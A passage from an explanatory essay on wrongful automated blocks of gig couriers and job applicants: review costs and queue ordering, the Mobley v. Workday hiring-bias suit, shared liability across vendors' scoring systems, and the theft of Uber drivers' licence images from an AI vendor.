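The longer review costs $9,375 more a day and saves 575 more couriers from wrongful blocks, at about $16 each. A courier loses more than that by missing a single evening of work. The cost per courier could easily be two or three times as high, because the photos that software rejects are harder than average and some people won't answer the call. Even then, the calls would be worth making. The platform skips them because it would pay the $16 while the courier bears the loss, which is another reason to make the platform pay for wrongful blocks.

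Sixty reviewers won't be enough, because the cases won't arrive evenly. If a fifth of the cases come between six and eight in the evening, the platform needs 42 reviewers working at once during those two hours.

A platform could shorten the queue without hurrying reviewers. If a second selfie with better instructions cleared half of the cases, 30 reviewers a day would be enough. The platform could also let a language model clear people but not keep them blocked, so that any mistake it made alone would favour the worker. But impostors would soon try to trick the model, so staff would have to recheck a sample of the accounts it reopened.

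Reports of violence should come first if the accused person is still working. A platform could rank the other cases by multiplying the chance that the worker is genuine by what she loses per hour, then dividing by the minutes needed to decide. A selfie case with an 80% chance of a genuine courier, a loss of $20 an hour and a five-minute call scores 3.2. A fraud dispute with a 50% chance, the same hourly loss and an hour of review scores about 0.17.

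It is sensible to review the selfie case first, but on a busy day the fraud dispute might never reach the front of the queue. The fraud dispute needs its own reviewers or a firm deadline. The same problem arises if a fraud score sets the order, because innocent people with high scores would always wait longest.

### Job applicants and *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers also use software to rank and screen applicants for ordinary jobs. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, concerns whether the software's supplier can be held liable for the results. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's system turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

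Workday sells software to employers and doesn't hire for them. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that it could be an agent of employers, since they had plausibly delegated to Workday the traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

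In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the legal test at that stage a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

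The two sides disagree about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

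Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It says two different companies built the three features at issue, each customer turns on and configures them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

That last argument may well be true, and it shows why applicants need notice. A courier knows when the app has locked her out, but a job applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether software ranked her 400th or a recruiter preferred somebody else. If employers had to tell applicants when software screened them, and keep a record of the result, the two sides wouldn't have to argue three years later about what the software did.

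Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people seldom join such a lawsuit over jobs they got. A better comparison would check whether, among all applicants, older people did worse where employers had switched the features on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Platforms that don't record race likewise lack the data to compare outcomes by race.

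Another obstacle to the age claim is Workday's argument, reported by HR Dive, that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on paper but harm older people. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

Some of the eight requirements would have to change for applicants. Lost pay is hard to calculate for a job someone might never have got, so a quick second look before the employer fills the post helps more than compensation later. An applicant may also need another way to show her ability, much as the courier needs another way to prove her identity.

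AI agents that manage existing staff raise a different problem, because they can take someone's work away without making a decision that looks worth appealing. If an agent cuts the work it offers a courier by 10% every week, after eight weeks she gets 43% of what she used to, even though nobody has suspended her. The Dutch class action over Uber's pay software raises a similar complaint. One solution would be to give workers a right to reasons and a review whenever their offers fall by, say, 30% in a month while they are available for the same hours.

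### When several companies' systems contribute

Suppose one vendor's software scores a courier's selfie at 78, just below the platform's threshold of 80. A second vendor's fraud software raises her risk score because of the failed check. A third company's language model summarises her file as "multiple identity concerns". The platform's own agent then closes her account, though all three marks against her come from one bad photo.

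The face vendor's excuse is that it didn't choose the threshold, the second vendor's is that it only supplied a score, and the third's is that it only wrote a summary. The platform can say that it relied on three respected products. All of this may be true. Workday's defence is similar.

The platform should have to answer to the courier for the whole decision. It controls her account, chose the vendors and set the threshold, and she may not even know that the vendors exist. If a vendor was at fault, the platform can recover the money from it under their contract. Connecticut seems to have taken a similar approach to employers. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state law in force since 1 October bars them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

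There is a good case for making vendors liable too. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If a product like that wrongly marks down people with a gap in their careers, the same person could be turned down by hundreds of employers, and no single employer would see the pattern. Only the vendor could find the fault and fix it for everybody. But a vendor shouldn't have to pay because a customer set an absurd threshold against its advice, so courts need to know who chose each setting.

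To support appeals, the platform should keep a record of each decision that includes the software versions, input data, output scores, thresholds, and the name of anyone who approved the result. Its contracts should require vendors to hand over their part of the record when a worker appeals. A reversal also has to reach every vendor. If the fraud company keeps the courier's failed selfie on file and sells scores to other apps, she could win her appeal and still lose her account on another app.

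### The theft of Uber drivers' licence images

Offering more ways to prove identity can also create more copies of identity documents. In October 2026, hackers broke into an AI vendor, Fireworks AI, and stole images of Uber drivers' licences.

The main primary source is Uber's notice of 10 November on the California attorney general's website. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) summarises it. The vendor told Uber on 9 October that someone had misused its credentials, and four days later Uber's investigation found that the intruder had accessed personal information. Uber offered the people affected free credit monitoring and said it had found no misuse of the data so far. Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026) reports that 149,346 people were affected, citing a filing with the Texas authorities.

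The hackers also got names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that, according to Uber, no alarm went off because the intruders used valid credentials. A criminal could use a licence image to try to open an account in a driver's name, and the driver might then have to answer for what the criminal did.

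Michal Komorski, one of the drivers, has sued Fireworks AI. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes him as a former driver who says he uploaded his licence when he signed up. If his licence was among those stolen, someone was still storing it after he had stopped driving. Uber may have had a legal reason to keep it, but every year of storage adds to the risk of theft.

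Uber had lost drivers' data before. In 2016, outsiders downloaded the names and licence numbers of around 600,000 drivers from a cloud service, as Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, admitted in *2016 data incident*.

A platform can check identity without building such a collection. An agent can look at the courier's face and passport on a video call and record only that they matched, so a thief could steal nothing but that result.

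Deleting everything immediately would harm appeals, though. Manjang's case depended on a selfie that Uber at first couldn't view. A platform could send the courier a copy of the rejected picture immediately and delete its own after the appeal deadline. The courier would then still have the evidence if a dispute arose later.
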